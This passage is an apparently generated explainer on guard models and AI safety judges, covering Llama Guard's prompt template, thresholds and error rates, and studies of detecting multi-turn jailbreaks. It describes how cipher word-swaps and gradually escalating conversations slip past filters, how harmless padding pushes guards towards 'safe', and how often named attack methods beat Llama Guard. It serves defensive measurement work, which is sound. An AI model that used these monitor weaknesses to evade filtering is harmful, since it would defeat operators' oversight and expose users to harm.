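# Does scoring whole conversations fix guard models, and why do AI safety judges change their verdicts?

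## What guard models and safety judges do

A guard model is a classifier that labels messages to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe, usually so that the chatbot's operator can block the unsafe ones. It runs while the user waits for an answer. A safety judge is a language model that labels a chatbot's replies as harmful or not. Researchers run it on stored replies to measure how safe the chatbot is, and they report its verdicts only as a percentage in a results table. Many guards are also language models, so one model can do both jobs.

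### Blocking messages and scoring replies

Llama Guard, a family of guards from Meta, is the usual example. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the first version from the smallest Llama 2 model, mainly because it is easier and cheaper to run. That model has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). They trained it further on three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies, and kept the rest for testing.

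An operator can use such a guard as an input filter, which labels the user's message before the chatbot answers, or as an output filter, which labels the chatbot's reply before the user gets it. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card for the April 2025 version, input filtering catches unsafe content early, while output filtering gives the chatbot a chance to handle a bad request well, so that only unsafe replies are blocked. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

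In a safety test, researchers send a few hundred harmful requests to a target model (the chatbot whose safety they want to measure) and count how many replies are harmful. Human annotators cost too much for most projects, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a critique of safety testing, so an automated judge usually does the counting. They found no standard judge. Some teams train their own, some use one from a public benchmark such as HarmBench or StrongREJECT, and others write custom instructions for a general model such as GPT. A few teams don't report how they scored the replies.

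An output filter and a judge both take a request and a reply and return a verdict. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues ran Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 on 54,179 replies from eight chatbots. They reported the share of replies each guard flagged, its "unsafe rate", to describe the guards, but the same counts split by chatbot would measure the chatbots' safety. They also gave Llama Guard's instructions to two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI did not develop as guards, and those worked as guards too. *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024), a paper on attacks, sorts its results by Llama Guard's six harm categories. Qwen's technical report on its own guard, Qwen3Guard (2025), describes using the guard's verdicts on replies as the feedback signal in a chatbot's training.

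### From policy to verdict

Each time the operator's software consults Llama Guard, it assembles one block of text that opens with the task (check the user's messages, or check the chatbot's) and the policy, a numbered list of forbidden categories. Llama Guard 4 has fourteen by default, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters, and operators can rewrite the list. To prepare the first version for such changes, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the correct answer to "safe". A verdict of "safe" therefore means only that nothing on the list applies. Some newer guards rely on the supplied policy even more. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which the model received several policies at once, at the time of use, and an answer counted as accurate only if the model got every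 policy right.

The transcript comes next, with each message marked User or Agent. According to *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta's documentation of the template, a request to label the user's message must leave out the chatbot's reply. A request to label the reply must include the user's message, because it gives important context. The instruction follows, telling the guard to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from the chosen side. The guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on the second.

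A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, and Inan and colleagues take the guard's score from the probability of the first word of its answer. The operator then picks a threshold. If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 lets the message through and a threshold of 0.3 blocks it. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a software library for running guards, lists 0.5 as the default on its *duo guard* page.

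Qwen3Guard can label content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Its strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. Qwen scored both modes with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only when a guard catches most harmful items and most of its flags are correct. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users, the largest Qwen3Guard got 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another test set, Aegis, strict mode did better, with 91.4 against 76.0. The two sets evidently draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Qwen reports an average of 90.0 for English prompts, using the better mode for each test set. An operator with unlabelled traffic can't tell which mode would score better.

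### Receiving the history is not judging the conversation

With single-message scoring, the guard gets one message, or one request and its reply, without the earlier conversation. With history-aware scoring, it gets the conversation so far, and the operator asks for a verdict on the latest message or on the whole conversation. Llama Guard's template has room for earlier turns. Meta's worked example includes two exchanges, but the instruction limits the verdict to the chatbot's last message. For the first Llama Guard, Meta asked for an assessment of the user or agent "in the above conversation", but the templates for Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 restrict the assessment to the last message.

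The first version of Llama Guard could accept a long conversation, but its training data held none. Inan and colleagues took existing conversations, kept only the opening message of each and generated new replies to it. By the third version, Meta had added some multi-turn conversations, which the card for *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists alongside single-turn ones in its multilingual data.

Other recent guards differ in how they treat history:

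- Qwen3Guard (October 2025) receives the dialogue as context and labels the latest query or the reply, much as Llama Guard does.
- Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), which came out in August, answers yes or no to a policy question about a prompt, a reply or a pair of the two. Its input can run to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), enough for a long conversation, but Mistral does not list conversations among the things it classifies.
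- *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, the card of another 2026 guard, describes a fast classifier for a single window of text and a slower monitor that slides along longer inputs, multi-turn history included. It covers the user's side only.
- *SingGuard NSFA 2B GGUF*, also from 2026, is the card of a guard for AI agents that works on single turns.

The software around a guard model can further limit its input. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for *Llama Guard* passes along only one user prompt and, if the developer chooses, one reply, so a guard that can take conversation history may never receive any.

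Suppose a user chats with a chatbot about the man next door. Over four messages, the user mentions that the neighbor leaves at half past seven, gets home around six, sends his dog to a sitter on Thursdays and spends most weekends at his sister's. The chatbot makes friendly conversation. In the fifth message, the user asks how to tell whether a house is empty.

Under single-message scoring, the guard receives only that question. Delivery drivers and people worried about an elderly relative have reason to ask it. Burglary falls under Llama Guard's second category, non-violent crimes, but nothing in the question suggests burglary, so "safe" is a sensible verdict on that text alone. An output filter would also receive the chatbot's reply, which might list signs such as uncollected post and dark windows. A home-security leaflet might contain the same list.

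With the history included, the same question follows a timetable of one man's absences, and burglary becomes a plausible reading. If the user had mentioned holding a spare key and watering his plants, the history would support the harmless reading instead. In both cases, the template tells the guard to label only the fifth message. The guard may use the other four as context, but its instructions don't include judging whether the five together look like preparation for a break-in, and it wouldn't flag any of the first four alone. An operator who wants a verdict on the whole conversation has to rewrite the instruction or combine the separate verdicts, for instance by the any-turn rule, which flags a conversation if any of its turns is flagged.

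Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecGuard* that most guards classify single messages or exchanges, and that even when a guard receives the full history, its verdict does not refer to how the turns relate in time. They have a reason to stress this gap, because they are proposing a rival method that checks a conversation against written rules about sequences of turns. The wording of Meta's template supports their claim about what the guard has to label, but only an experiment can show how much earlier turns still influence a guard's verdict.

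Irrelevant text can also change a guard's verdict. She et al. compared verdicts on harmful requests with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added. On average, the verdict changed in 10.9% of cases for input filters and 8.4% for output filters. Llama Guard 4, used as an input filter, changed its verdict on 24% of the requests, and about nine in ten of those changes went from right to wrong. The passages tended to push verdicts towards "safe". These rates don't carry over to the neighbor case, because encyclopedia text is not chat history, but four friendly turns before a bad request could plausibly have a similar effect.

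### Counting the errors

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 replies from one chatbot, and careful human labels, taken here as correct, put 100 of them down as harmful.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 99 | 801 | 900 |
| All replies | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR, also known as recall) is the share of harmful items that the guard or judge flags, here 69 of 100, or 69%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 99 of 900, or 11%. The mix of harmful and harmless replies is invented, but Meta published both rates for Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on English text. The rates are averages over the harm categories in Meta's in-house test set, so a different test set would give different figures.

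The harmful-response rate is the share of a target model's replies that the judge labels harmful. When the requests are attacks, researchers call it the attack success rate. In the table, the judge flags 168 of 1,000 replies, or 16.8%, although only 10% are harmful. Most of the flags are false alarms because harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones. The measured rate therefore depends on how common harmless replies are, as well as on the judge's two error rates.

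The judge overstates the rate by 6.8 percentage points (the difference between the two percentages), which is 68% of the true value. The swing is the highest minus the lowest harmful-response rate for one target model when only the judge's set-up, such as the wording of its instructions, changes.

The judge and the human labels agree on 870 of the 1,000 replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 900. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, and here it is about 0.45. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items, such as two judges' orderings of ten chatbots from safest to least safe. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Self-agreement is how often a judge repeats its verdict when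 given the identical input again, so a judge that is always wrong can still have perfect self-agreement.

False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If a guard flags 11% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent across turns, the any-turn rule flags about 44% of harmless five-turn conversations. The real figure would probably be lower because turns in one conversation resemble each other, but longer conversations still give the guard more chances to err. Beyer and colleagues point to the same effect in safety tests, where each repeated attempt at an attack adds another chance of a false positive.

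One open question is whether guards miss less when they receive the whole conversation, and how many extra false alarms that causes. Another is why a judge's verdict on the same reply changes with the wording of its instructions or the order of its answer options. The questions are connected because a judge's errors on long conversations also distort safety measurements. If a laboratory tests the neighbor conversation and gives its judge only the last question and reply, the judge will probably pass the reply for the same reason the guard passed the question, and the chatbot will look safer than it is. Using the same model and set-up as both output filter and judge makes the measurement even less reliable. The judge would label every reply that the filter let through as harmless, so the measured rate of harmful replies after filtering would be close to zero however many got out.

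## The same conversations scored with and without their history

The most direct test of whether history helps a guard is to run it on the same conversations with and without the earlier turns. If nothing else differs between the runs, the history must explain any change in the verdicts. Usually something else does differ, most often how strict the guard effectively is.

### What has to stay the same

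The guard needs the same weights in both runs. If researchers train one model on single messages and another on conversations, the runs differ in training as well as input. The conversations, their labels and the question put to the guard also have to match. If the guard labels the last message in one run and the whole conversation in the other, it is performing two different tasks.

The threshold is easier to overlook. Suppose that adding history raises every score by 0.2, so the ranking of the conversations stays the same. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the guard flags more of the harmful conversations and more of the harmless ones. Its TPR rises, but the operator could have got the same increase without history by lowering the threshold to 0.3. The TPRs of the two runs are comparable if each run has its own threshold, chosen on labelled examples outside the test set so that both runs have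 the same FPR.

Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting ROC-AUC, the probability that a random harmful conversation gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Since it covers every threshold, including ones no operator would use, it can hide a difference at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice.

The harmful and harmless conversations also need to be alike in everything except harm. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, report that in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn. A program that only counts turns therefore gets a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, and a guard that sees the history could use the same clue. In their own test set, Mishra and colleagues gave every conversation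 eight user turns, and they set each detector's threshold on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. Subject matter still distorted the results in one group, where the harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and the harmful ones were about invented people. A simple formula that partly counted names got a ROC-AUC of 0.159 on that group, far worse than guessing.

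### An early comparison, from 2021

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, tested how context affects safety labels using DiaSafety, a dataset of more than 11,000 pairs of one message and one reply. They kept only replies that looked safe to annotators who read them alone, then labelled each reply again with the message it answered. For example, "I think so" becomes harmful when it answers a racist generalisation.

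They trained classifiers on these pairs from RoBERTa, a small language model. The classifiers reached an F1 of 84.0 with the message and 70.6 without it. Context helped most with replies that insult the user, where F1 rose from 63.0 to 85.2. It helped least with unqualified medical advice (90.9 to 94.5), because the reply's medical wording is often enough to identify it. An ablation of this kind normally involves training a second set of classifiers without the context, in which case the weights differ as well as the input. They also selected replies in a way that guaranteed context would matter, so the 13-point gain doesn't measure how often it matters in ordinary traffic.

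Sun and colleagues also ran two existing toxicity detectors without retraining them, which comes closer to a clean comparison. When Detoxify, an open-source model, received the message as well as the reply, its F1 on unsafe replies rose from 9.9 to 56.9, but its F1 on safe replies fell from 70.4 to 61.7. From the published scores and the dataset's mix of safe and unsafe replies, we can estimate that its TPR rose from about 5% to about 59% and its FPR from about 2% to about 41%. Results for Perspective API, a free online toxicity detector, were similar.

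Most of this change comes from Detoxify becoming stricter. It also got somewhat better at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. The average of its success rates on the two kinds rose from 51.5% to 59.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to toxic language in some of the users' messages. If they are right, Detoxify was often reacting to the user's words but was scored as if it had judged the chatbot's reply.

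### How the any-turn rule adds up false alarms

DiaSafety has only one message of context. In a longer conversation, a guard gives a verdict at every turn, and most of the evidence below uses the any-turn rule to combine those verdicts.

Let f be the guard's FPR on a single turn and T the number of turns. The guard passes one harmless turn with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent across turns, it passes all T turns with probability (1 − f)^T, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

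1 − (1 − f)^T.

With f at 2% and ten turns, this is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

| False-positive rate per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

A false-positive rate of 2% per turn is realistic for a widely used guard. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering encrypted prompts, Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. An operator who wants to flag no more than 2% of harmless ten-turn conversations needs a per-turn rate of about 0.2%, about a ninth of Llama Guard's.

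If the errors are not independent, the rate for ten-turn conversations can be anywhere from 2% to 20%. It would be 2% if the false alarms occurred at every turn of the same few conversations, and 10 × 2%, or 20%, if no conversation had more than one.

The rule also gives the guard more chances to flag a longer conversation, so TPR and FPR both rise with length. Under history-aware scoring, the input at turn six includes the first five turns, so verdicts at neighbouring turns should agree more often than verdicts on separate messages do. False alarms would then be concentrated in fewer conversations, so a guard could flag fewer harmless conversations with history even if its error rate on each input stayed the same.

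### Replaying the TomGibbs conversations

The most detailed replay uses the TomGibbs dataset. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues built it from word-substitution ciphers for *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024). The attacker gives the chatbot a list of word swaps and then an innocent-looking instruction to decode. In the paper's harmless illustration, "build an interesting birdhouse" decodes to "write an academic paper". Each attack exists both as one complete prompt and as a series of short messages, most containing a single word swap. One published example takes twelve messages.

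The dataset has two kinds of harmless control with the same format, and both have innocent goals. The completely benign examples also use innocent vocabulary, while the semi-benign ones use alarming vocabulary, as in a request for ways to prevent domestic abuse.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, replayed 896 of these conversations, 568 of them harmful. They compared two detectors that share an encoder, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They first trained the encoder to place harmful texts close together and far from harmless ones. For the prototype detector, they then grouped the texts of each class into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a "prototype". A new text gets the score

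exp(−d_h/τ) / [exp(−d_h/τ) + exp(−d_b/τ)],

where d_h is its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_b is its distance to the nearest benign one, and τ controls how sharply the score responds. A text equally far from both scores 0.5. The other detector is an ordinary classifier trained on the encoder's output.

In one run, the detectors received only the current user message. In the other, they received all the user's messages up to that point. The any-turn rule turned the verdicts into one result per conversation. For the prototype detector, Qiu and Li report:

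| | Current turn only | With user history |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.23% | 89.29% |
| False-positive rate | 51.22% | 21.95% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 6.34% | 4.23% |

With history, false alarms fell from 168 to 72 and misses from 36 to 24, so 96 of the 108 errors it prevented were false alarms. On this evidence, history mainly helped the detector clear harmless conversations. The detector cleared all 48 of the completely benign conversations it had wrongly flagged from single messages. It still flagged 45% of the semi-benign ones, down from 75%.

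The ordinary classifier flagged every conversation in both runs, so its accuracy of 63.39% is the share of harmful conversations in the test. On complete prompts, it had been the better detector, with 95.31% accuracy against 89.73%. The format of the data may explain why it flagged everything. In Gibbs and colleagues' template, every multi-turn conversation opens with the same sentence about substituting words. The first turn has no history, so its input is the same in both runs. A detector that flags that sentence will flag every conversation, with or without history, however well it handles the rest.

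Qiu and Li chose both detectors' thresholds on complete prompts and kept them for the replay. This favours the history run, because by the last turn the accumulated messages are close to a complete prompt, while a single message is only a fragment. With its own threshold, the current-turn run would probably have produced fewer false alarms, narrowing the 12-point gap in accuracy.

A new threshold couldn't remove the whole advantage, however, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms but never reduces misses. If the current-turn run's threshold were raised until its FPR was also about 22%, it would still miss at least 6.34% of the 568 harmful conversations, against 4.23% with history, a difference of at least 12 conversations. An operator would be more likely to want an FPR of 1% or 2%, and the published figures don't show which run would do better at those rates.

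The result also depends on the version of the encoder. Qiu and Li trained it for five further rounds, and the figures above come from the last. Adding history raised the prototype detector's accuracy in all five, by about 9 to 13 points, and lowered its FPR each time. Misses fell in three rounds and rose in two, from 2.82% to 4.93% in the first and from 1.41% to 4.23% in the fourth. In the fourth round, the ordinary classifier no longer flagged everything, and adding history cut its FPR from 80.49% to 30.49% but raised its misses from zero to 1.94%. Where false alarms fall and misses rise, the detector may just have become more lenient, and checking this would require a comparison at equal FPR. All five rounds used the same test conversations, so their results aren't independent.

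There are other reasons not to apply the result to ordinary chat. The replay contains only the user's messages, but a deployed guard can also receive the chatbot's replies, which may reveal where a conversation is heading or fill the input with harmless text. A cipher also makes history necessary by design, because a message that pairs "birdhouse" with "paper" has no meaning until the instruction arrives. In the example of the neighbor's empty house, by contrast, every message is an ordinary sentence, and the guard would have to infer a purpose from them. Finally, the detectors were also trained on other examples of the same cipher format, an advantage a general-purpose guard would lack.

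### The same attacks against an off-the-shelf guard

Gibbs and colleagues had already run a paired test on their own attacks, with less encouraging results. They tested NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding safety rules to chatbots, and a simpler filter of their own that uses a language model to sort each message into harm categories. They ran each one with and without the conversation history, on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used the any-turn rule to decide whether an attack counted as blocked.

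With GPT-3.5, history made both filters miss more attacks. NeMo missed 45.5% without history and 62.2% with it, while the simpler filter went from 5.2% to 17.5%. With GPT-4, neither filter missed any attacks with or without history, so history could not have improved the results.

NeMo's perfect score with GPT-4 means little, because it also flagged 96.1% of the completely benign conversations. Its instructions forbid "garbled language", which a cipher produces whether or not the goal is harmful. With GPT-4, the simpler filter flagged only 2.1% of the completely benign conversations, but 35.71% of the semi-benign ones. Gibbs and colleagues don't report these false-alarm rates separately with and without the history, so it's unclear whether the GPT-3.5 filters became worse at recognising attacks when they received the history or more lenient towards everything.

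The way NeMo's template adds the history may also have hurt its results. The template pastes the earlier conversation and the new message together under the single label "User message", so GPT-3.5 had to judge one long text with nothing marking which part was new.

Another of their results shows how much the any-turn rule contributes. The simpler filter with GPT-4 let through 14.1% of attacks when it received each one as a complete prompt, but none when it received the same content in pieces, even without history. The pieces add no information, but each gives the filter another chance to flag the attack, if only for a single alarming word. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that both filters often rely on harmful-sounding words rather than on what the message means.

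Published tests that run a standard guard on the same conversations with and without history are hard to find, and this one is from 2024, with models that are now old. Other studies come close but don't isolate the effect of history. *RealHarm* (2025) tested ten moderation systems on real chatbot failures. It replayed conversations turn by turn for the systems that accept history and applied the any-turn rule to separate messages for the others, so each condition has different systems in it. Mishra and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard full transcripts but had no single-message run for comparison. The effect of adding real earlier turns remains largely unmeasured for Llama Guard, the most familiar guard.

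### Harmless text can change a verdict too

Giving a guard the conversation history adds text as well as information, and the extra text can itself affect the verdict. The experiment with Wikipedia passages by She and colleagues isolates that effect better than any of the conversation studies, because only the added passages differed between runs.

On harmful requests, about one verdict in ten changed on average. The share that changed, or flip rate, varied widely among the five guards, from 3% to 24% for input filters and from 5% to 15% for output filters. On average, 72% of the input filters' changes went from right to wrong. The researchers checked 150 of the output filters' changes by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong.

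One passage was enough to change many verdicts, and going up to ten added few more, so length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. For Llama Guard 4, though, the share of changed verdicts that went from right to wrong rose from 55.1% with one passage to 94.7% with ten. The passages' relevance had no consistent effect on input filters. Random passages changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones for Llama Guard 3 and the two gpt-oss models, but more for Llama Guard 4.

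She and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,569 safe requests that sound dangerous. Input filters changed their verdicts about as often, in around 14% of cases, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. Most corrected false alarms, because the push towards "safe" that makes filters miss harmful requests also makes them flag fewer harmless ones. An operator could get much the same effect by raising the threshold for flagging a request, so the flip rate alone can't show that the filters had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This explanation fits the output filters less well. In a hand-checked sample of 50 of their changes on safe requests, 62% were for the worse, although 50 is a small sample for five guards.

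Telling the guards to ignore the passages helped only a little. This reduced the flip rate for three of the five input filters and all five output filters, but for four of the input filters it increased the share of flips that went from right to wrong. Giving the larger gpt-oss model more time to reason lowered its flip rate by about half a point as an input filter and 1.5 points as an output filter.

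These passages were in the user's request, not in earlier turns. But if earlier turns also push verdicts towards "safe", that would explain much of the cipher test results, where history let more attacks past GPT-3.5 and, in some of Qiu and Li's rounds, reduced false alarms but increased misses. Comparing runs with and without history can't separate this drift from real use of the history. A third run could do so by replacing the earlier turns with harmless filler of the same length. If the guard caught more attacks with the real history than with the filler, at the same FPR, the content of the earlier turns would be the likely reason.

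## Guards and detectors tested on multi-turn attacks

In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user seeks harmful help from a chatbot by spreading the request over several messages that each look harmless. The user may start with general questions and get more specific, split the request into parts, or claim an innocent purpose such as writing a novel. Most of these attacks use ordinary sentences, as in the example of the neighbor's empty house, so a guard can't rely on strange text, such as a cipher, to detect them. It also has to let through harmless users who ask similar questions in a similar order.

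### Llama Guard with the whole conversation

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 against seven published attack methods. For each of 120 harmful requests, an attacking model wrote messages to a target model, Llama 3.1 8B, and adapted them to the replies. Llama Guard checked every reply, and a standard refusal replaced any reply it flagged.

The guard received the full conversation, with instructions to consider how the user's requests were developing and to treat a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation was heading towards harm. Its verdict was still on the last message. The table gives the percentage of the 120 requests on which each attack succeeded. The last column is for Miah and colleagues' own defence, also called TRACE.

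| Attack method | No defence | Llama Guard 3 with history | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 89.2 | 20.8 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 49.1 | 14.2 |
| ActorAttack | 45.0 | 20.8 | 4.2 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3 | 94.2 | 21.7 |
| ICON | 86.7 | 70.0 | 1.7 |
| FITD | 80.8 | 25.8 | 20.0 |
| AMA | 48.3 | 36.5 | 19.2 |
| Average | 74.9 | 55.1 | 14.5 |

Llama Guard reduced the average from 74.9% to 55.1%, but about two fifths of the total reduction came from FITD. Against X-Teaming, the guard made a difference of 1.6 points. Miah and colleagues did not test the guard on the latest exchange alone, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the history. But giving the guard the history and an instruction to use it was not enough to stop most of these attacks.

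The percentages are a strict measure of any defence, because all seven methods allow at least three attempts per request and only one has to succeed. If a guard stopped half of all attempts, independently of each other, an attacker with three tries would still succeed 87.5% of the time. Miah and colleagues therefore also calculated how much effort the attacker needed per success. With Llama Guard in place, a success with FITD took 4.8 times as much effort as without a defence, but X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks needed no extra effort. Each method also used its own judge to decide what counted as a success, and the choice of judge can change the measured success rate.

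Adding Llama Guard only slightly reduced the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the chatbot fully answered, from 93.0% to 90.3% across two prompt sets. These were single prompts, so the results don't show how often the guard would interrupt a long harmless conversation.

For TRACE, Miah and colleagues trained the target model itself, rather than a separate guard, to reason about the conversation before each answer. The model first looks for eleven signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then writes a harmless and a hostile interpretation of the user's intent and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. The risk score it derives from these determines whether it answers fully, answers only in general terms or declines.

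TRACE's average of 14.5% is far below Llama Guard's, and the chatbot still fully answered 93.3% of the harmless prompts. But TRACE was trained on conversations from five of the seven attack methods, with different harmful requests. On those five, TRACE averaged 12.5% and Llama Guard 64.7%, a gap of about 52 points. On the two methods it hadn't trained on, FITD and AMA, TRACE averaged 19.6% and Llama Guard 31.2%. That gap is about 12 points, although two methods are too few to measure it well.

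Much of TRACE's benefit seems to come from training the chatbot to reason in this way, because reminding it to consider the whole conversation worked less well. With the reminder alone, attacks succeeded 44.0% of the time and the chatbot fully answered only 61.1% of the harmless prompts. TRACE doesn't need a second model, as a guard does, but the chatbot has to write its reasoning at every turn, which takes about 250 tokens in ordinary conversations and 520 under attack.

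### A classifier over summaries of the turns

A language model that reads a conversation as one text compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conversation with 24 turns of 256 tokens each. Each layer of the network needs about 37.7 million comparisons to process the conversation as one text, but about 1.6 million to process the turns separately.

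Hu and colleagues at the security vendor Zscaler built their detector on this saving. One network summarizes each turn as a list of numbers. A second network compares the summaries to find patterns such as escalation or a return to a refused topic, and it can also use the individual words. The detector then gives a single verdict on the conversation.

They tested it on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations, for an F1 of 0.9394 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks and flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations.

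This comparison favours the detector, which Hu and colleagues trained on 98,626 conversations. The harmless conversations in the training and test sets came largely from the same four public collections, and the two sets covered much the same types of attack. Hu and colleagues removed overlapping conversations, but those that remained may still share a style. Most of the harmless conversations were ordinary chats, while the jailbreaks came from specialised attack collections, including one in which every conversation has exactly five turns. A trained detector could learn to recognise the collections, whereas Claude had no such training. Hu and colleagues also added artificial harmless conversations that resemble attacks in structure, which makes this shortcut less reliable.

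An F1 of 0.94 also depends on a test set in which 42% of conversations are jailbreaks. If only 100 of 100,000 conversations were jailbreaks, the same detector would catch about 92 of them and raise about 2,800 false alarms, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. Running it after every turn to stop an attack in progress would add more false alarms.

Adding the earlier turns brought no obvious gain for Llama 3.3 70B, another general model and one of the weaker baselines. It caught 36.2% of the jailbreaks from the last four turns alone and flagged 3.4% of the harmless conversations. When it answered three separate questions about the whole conversation and went by the majority, it caught 37.0% and flagged 3.2%. This isn't a clean test of the longer history, because the questions changed as well as the input.

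### Adding up the risk

Another approach is to keep a running score. Mishra and colleagues calculate theirs after each turn t as

αS₁(t) + βS₂(t) + γS₃(t),

where S₁ measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, S₂ how much sensitive information it has gathered, and S₃ how far the chatbot's refusals have declined. The three weights add up to 1, and the operator intervenes when the score passes a threshold.

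The simple form of the method barely beat guessing on Mishra and colleagues' artificial conversations, with a ROC-AUC of 0.598 compared with 0.5. At the threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it also flagged two thirds of the harmless ones.

They then trained a small network to interpret the signals turn by turn, and it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on the same test. When they had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates behind the conversations, then retrained and retested the network, the score fell to 0.829. The network had evidently succeeded partly by recognising phrases. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and the reworded conversations.

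The more demanding test used 750 attacks from CoSafe, which Mishra and colleagues describe as human-written, and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns. The network had trained only on artificial conversations, but it still ranked these fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.919 again. At the threshold chosen beforehand, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. To catch 90% of the attacks, it would have had to flag 16.2% of the ordinary chats. The ROC-AUC may overstate how well the network ranks conversations, because the attacks and the ordinary chats came from different collections.

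The threshold was a problem for the other variant too. At a threshold of 0.476, that variant flagged every ordinary chat in a separate sample, and at 0.492 it flagged none. Small differences between the sample and an operator's real traffic could therefore greatly change the rate of false alarms.

The network also did not generalise reliably to new kinds of attack. Mishra and colleagues trained it on four of their five attack types and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each type. The ROC-AUC ranged from 1.000, for attacks that wear down the chatbot's refusals, to 0.339, for attacks that split a harmful aim into fragments, and was worse than guessing on two of the five types.

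They also gave full transcripts to existing guards. The smallest Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 on the artificial conversations and 0.695 on the human-written ones. So a guard that receives full transcripts can separate one set of conversations almost perfectly and do badly on another. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 0.992 and 0.997, but this result needs checking because the same table gives it a false-positive rate of 100% at a true-positive rate of 90%, which would limit its ROC-AUC to at most 0.9.

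The running score was also not much faster than a small guard. Calculating the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, while Llama Guard took 84 milliseconds to read the whole transcript. At 128 turns, the signals took 1.7 seconds per turn because the software recalculated them over the growing conversation.

### Finding the turn that completes the harm

A risk score doesn't say when to intervene. If a guard stops a conversation at the first suspicious question, it will stop many harmless users, and if it waits for clear proof, the attacker may already have the information. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment as the first turn whose reply would complete what the attacker needs. In their notation, this turn is

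t* = min{t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1}.

Here g is the harmful goal and xₜ is the conversation up to and including the chatbot's proposed reply at turn t. Suff equals 1 if the information in xₜ would enable a capable person to achieve g. A harmless conversation never reaches a turn where Suff equals 1.

The definition depends on the chatbot's replies as well as the user's questions. If the chatbot answers only in general terms, the same questions may never add up to anything dangerous. Shen and colleagues' monitor, TurnGate, therefore holds back each reply until it decides whether to release it. They trained it in two stages from Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters. The second stage rewarded it for blocking at exactly the right turn and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

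For training and testing, they generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, with similar technical vocabulary in both groups. The test conversations used goals that did not appear in the training set. In the table, a harmful conversation counts as stopped if the detector blocked it at or before the critical turn.

| Detector | Input | Harmful stopped in time | Harmless stopped |
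|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | full conversation and proposed reply | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | summary | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | full conversation and proposed reply | 21.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | summary | 18.5% | 17.3% |
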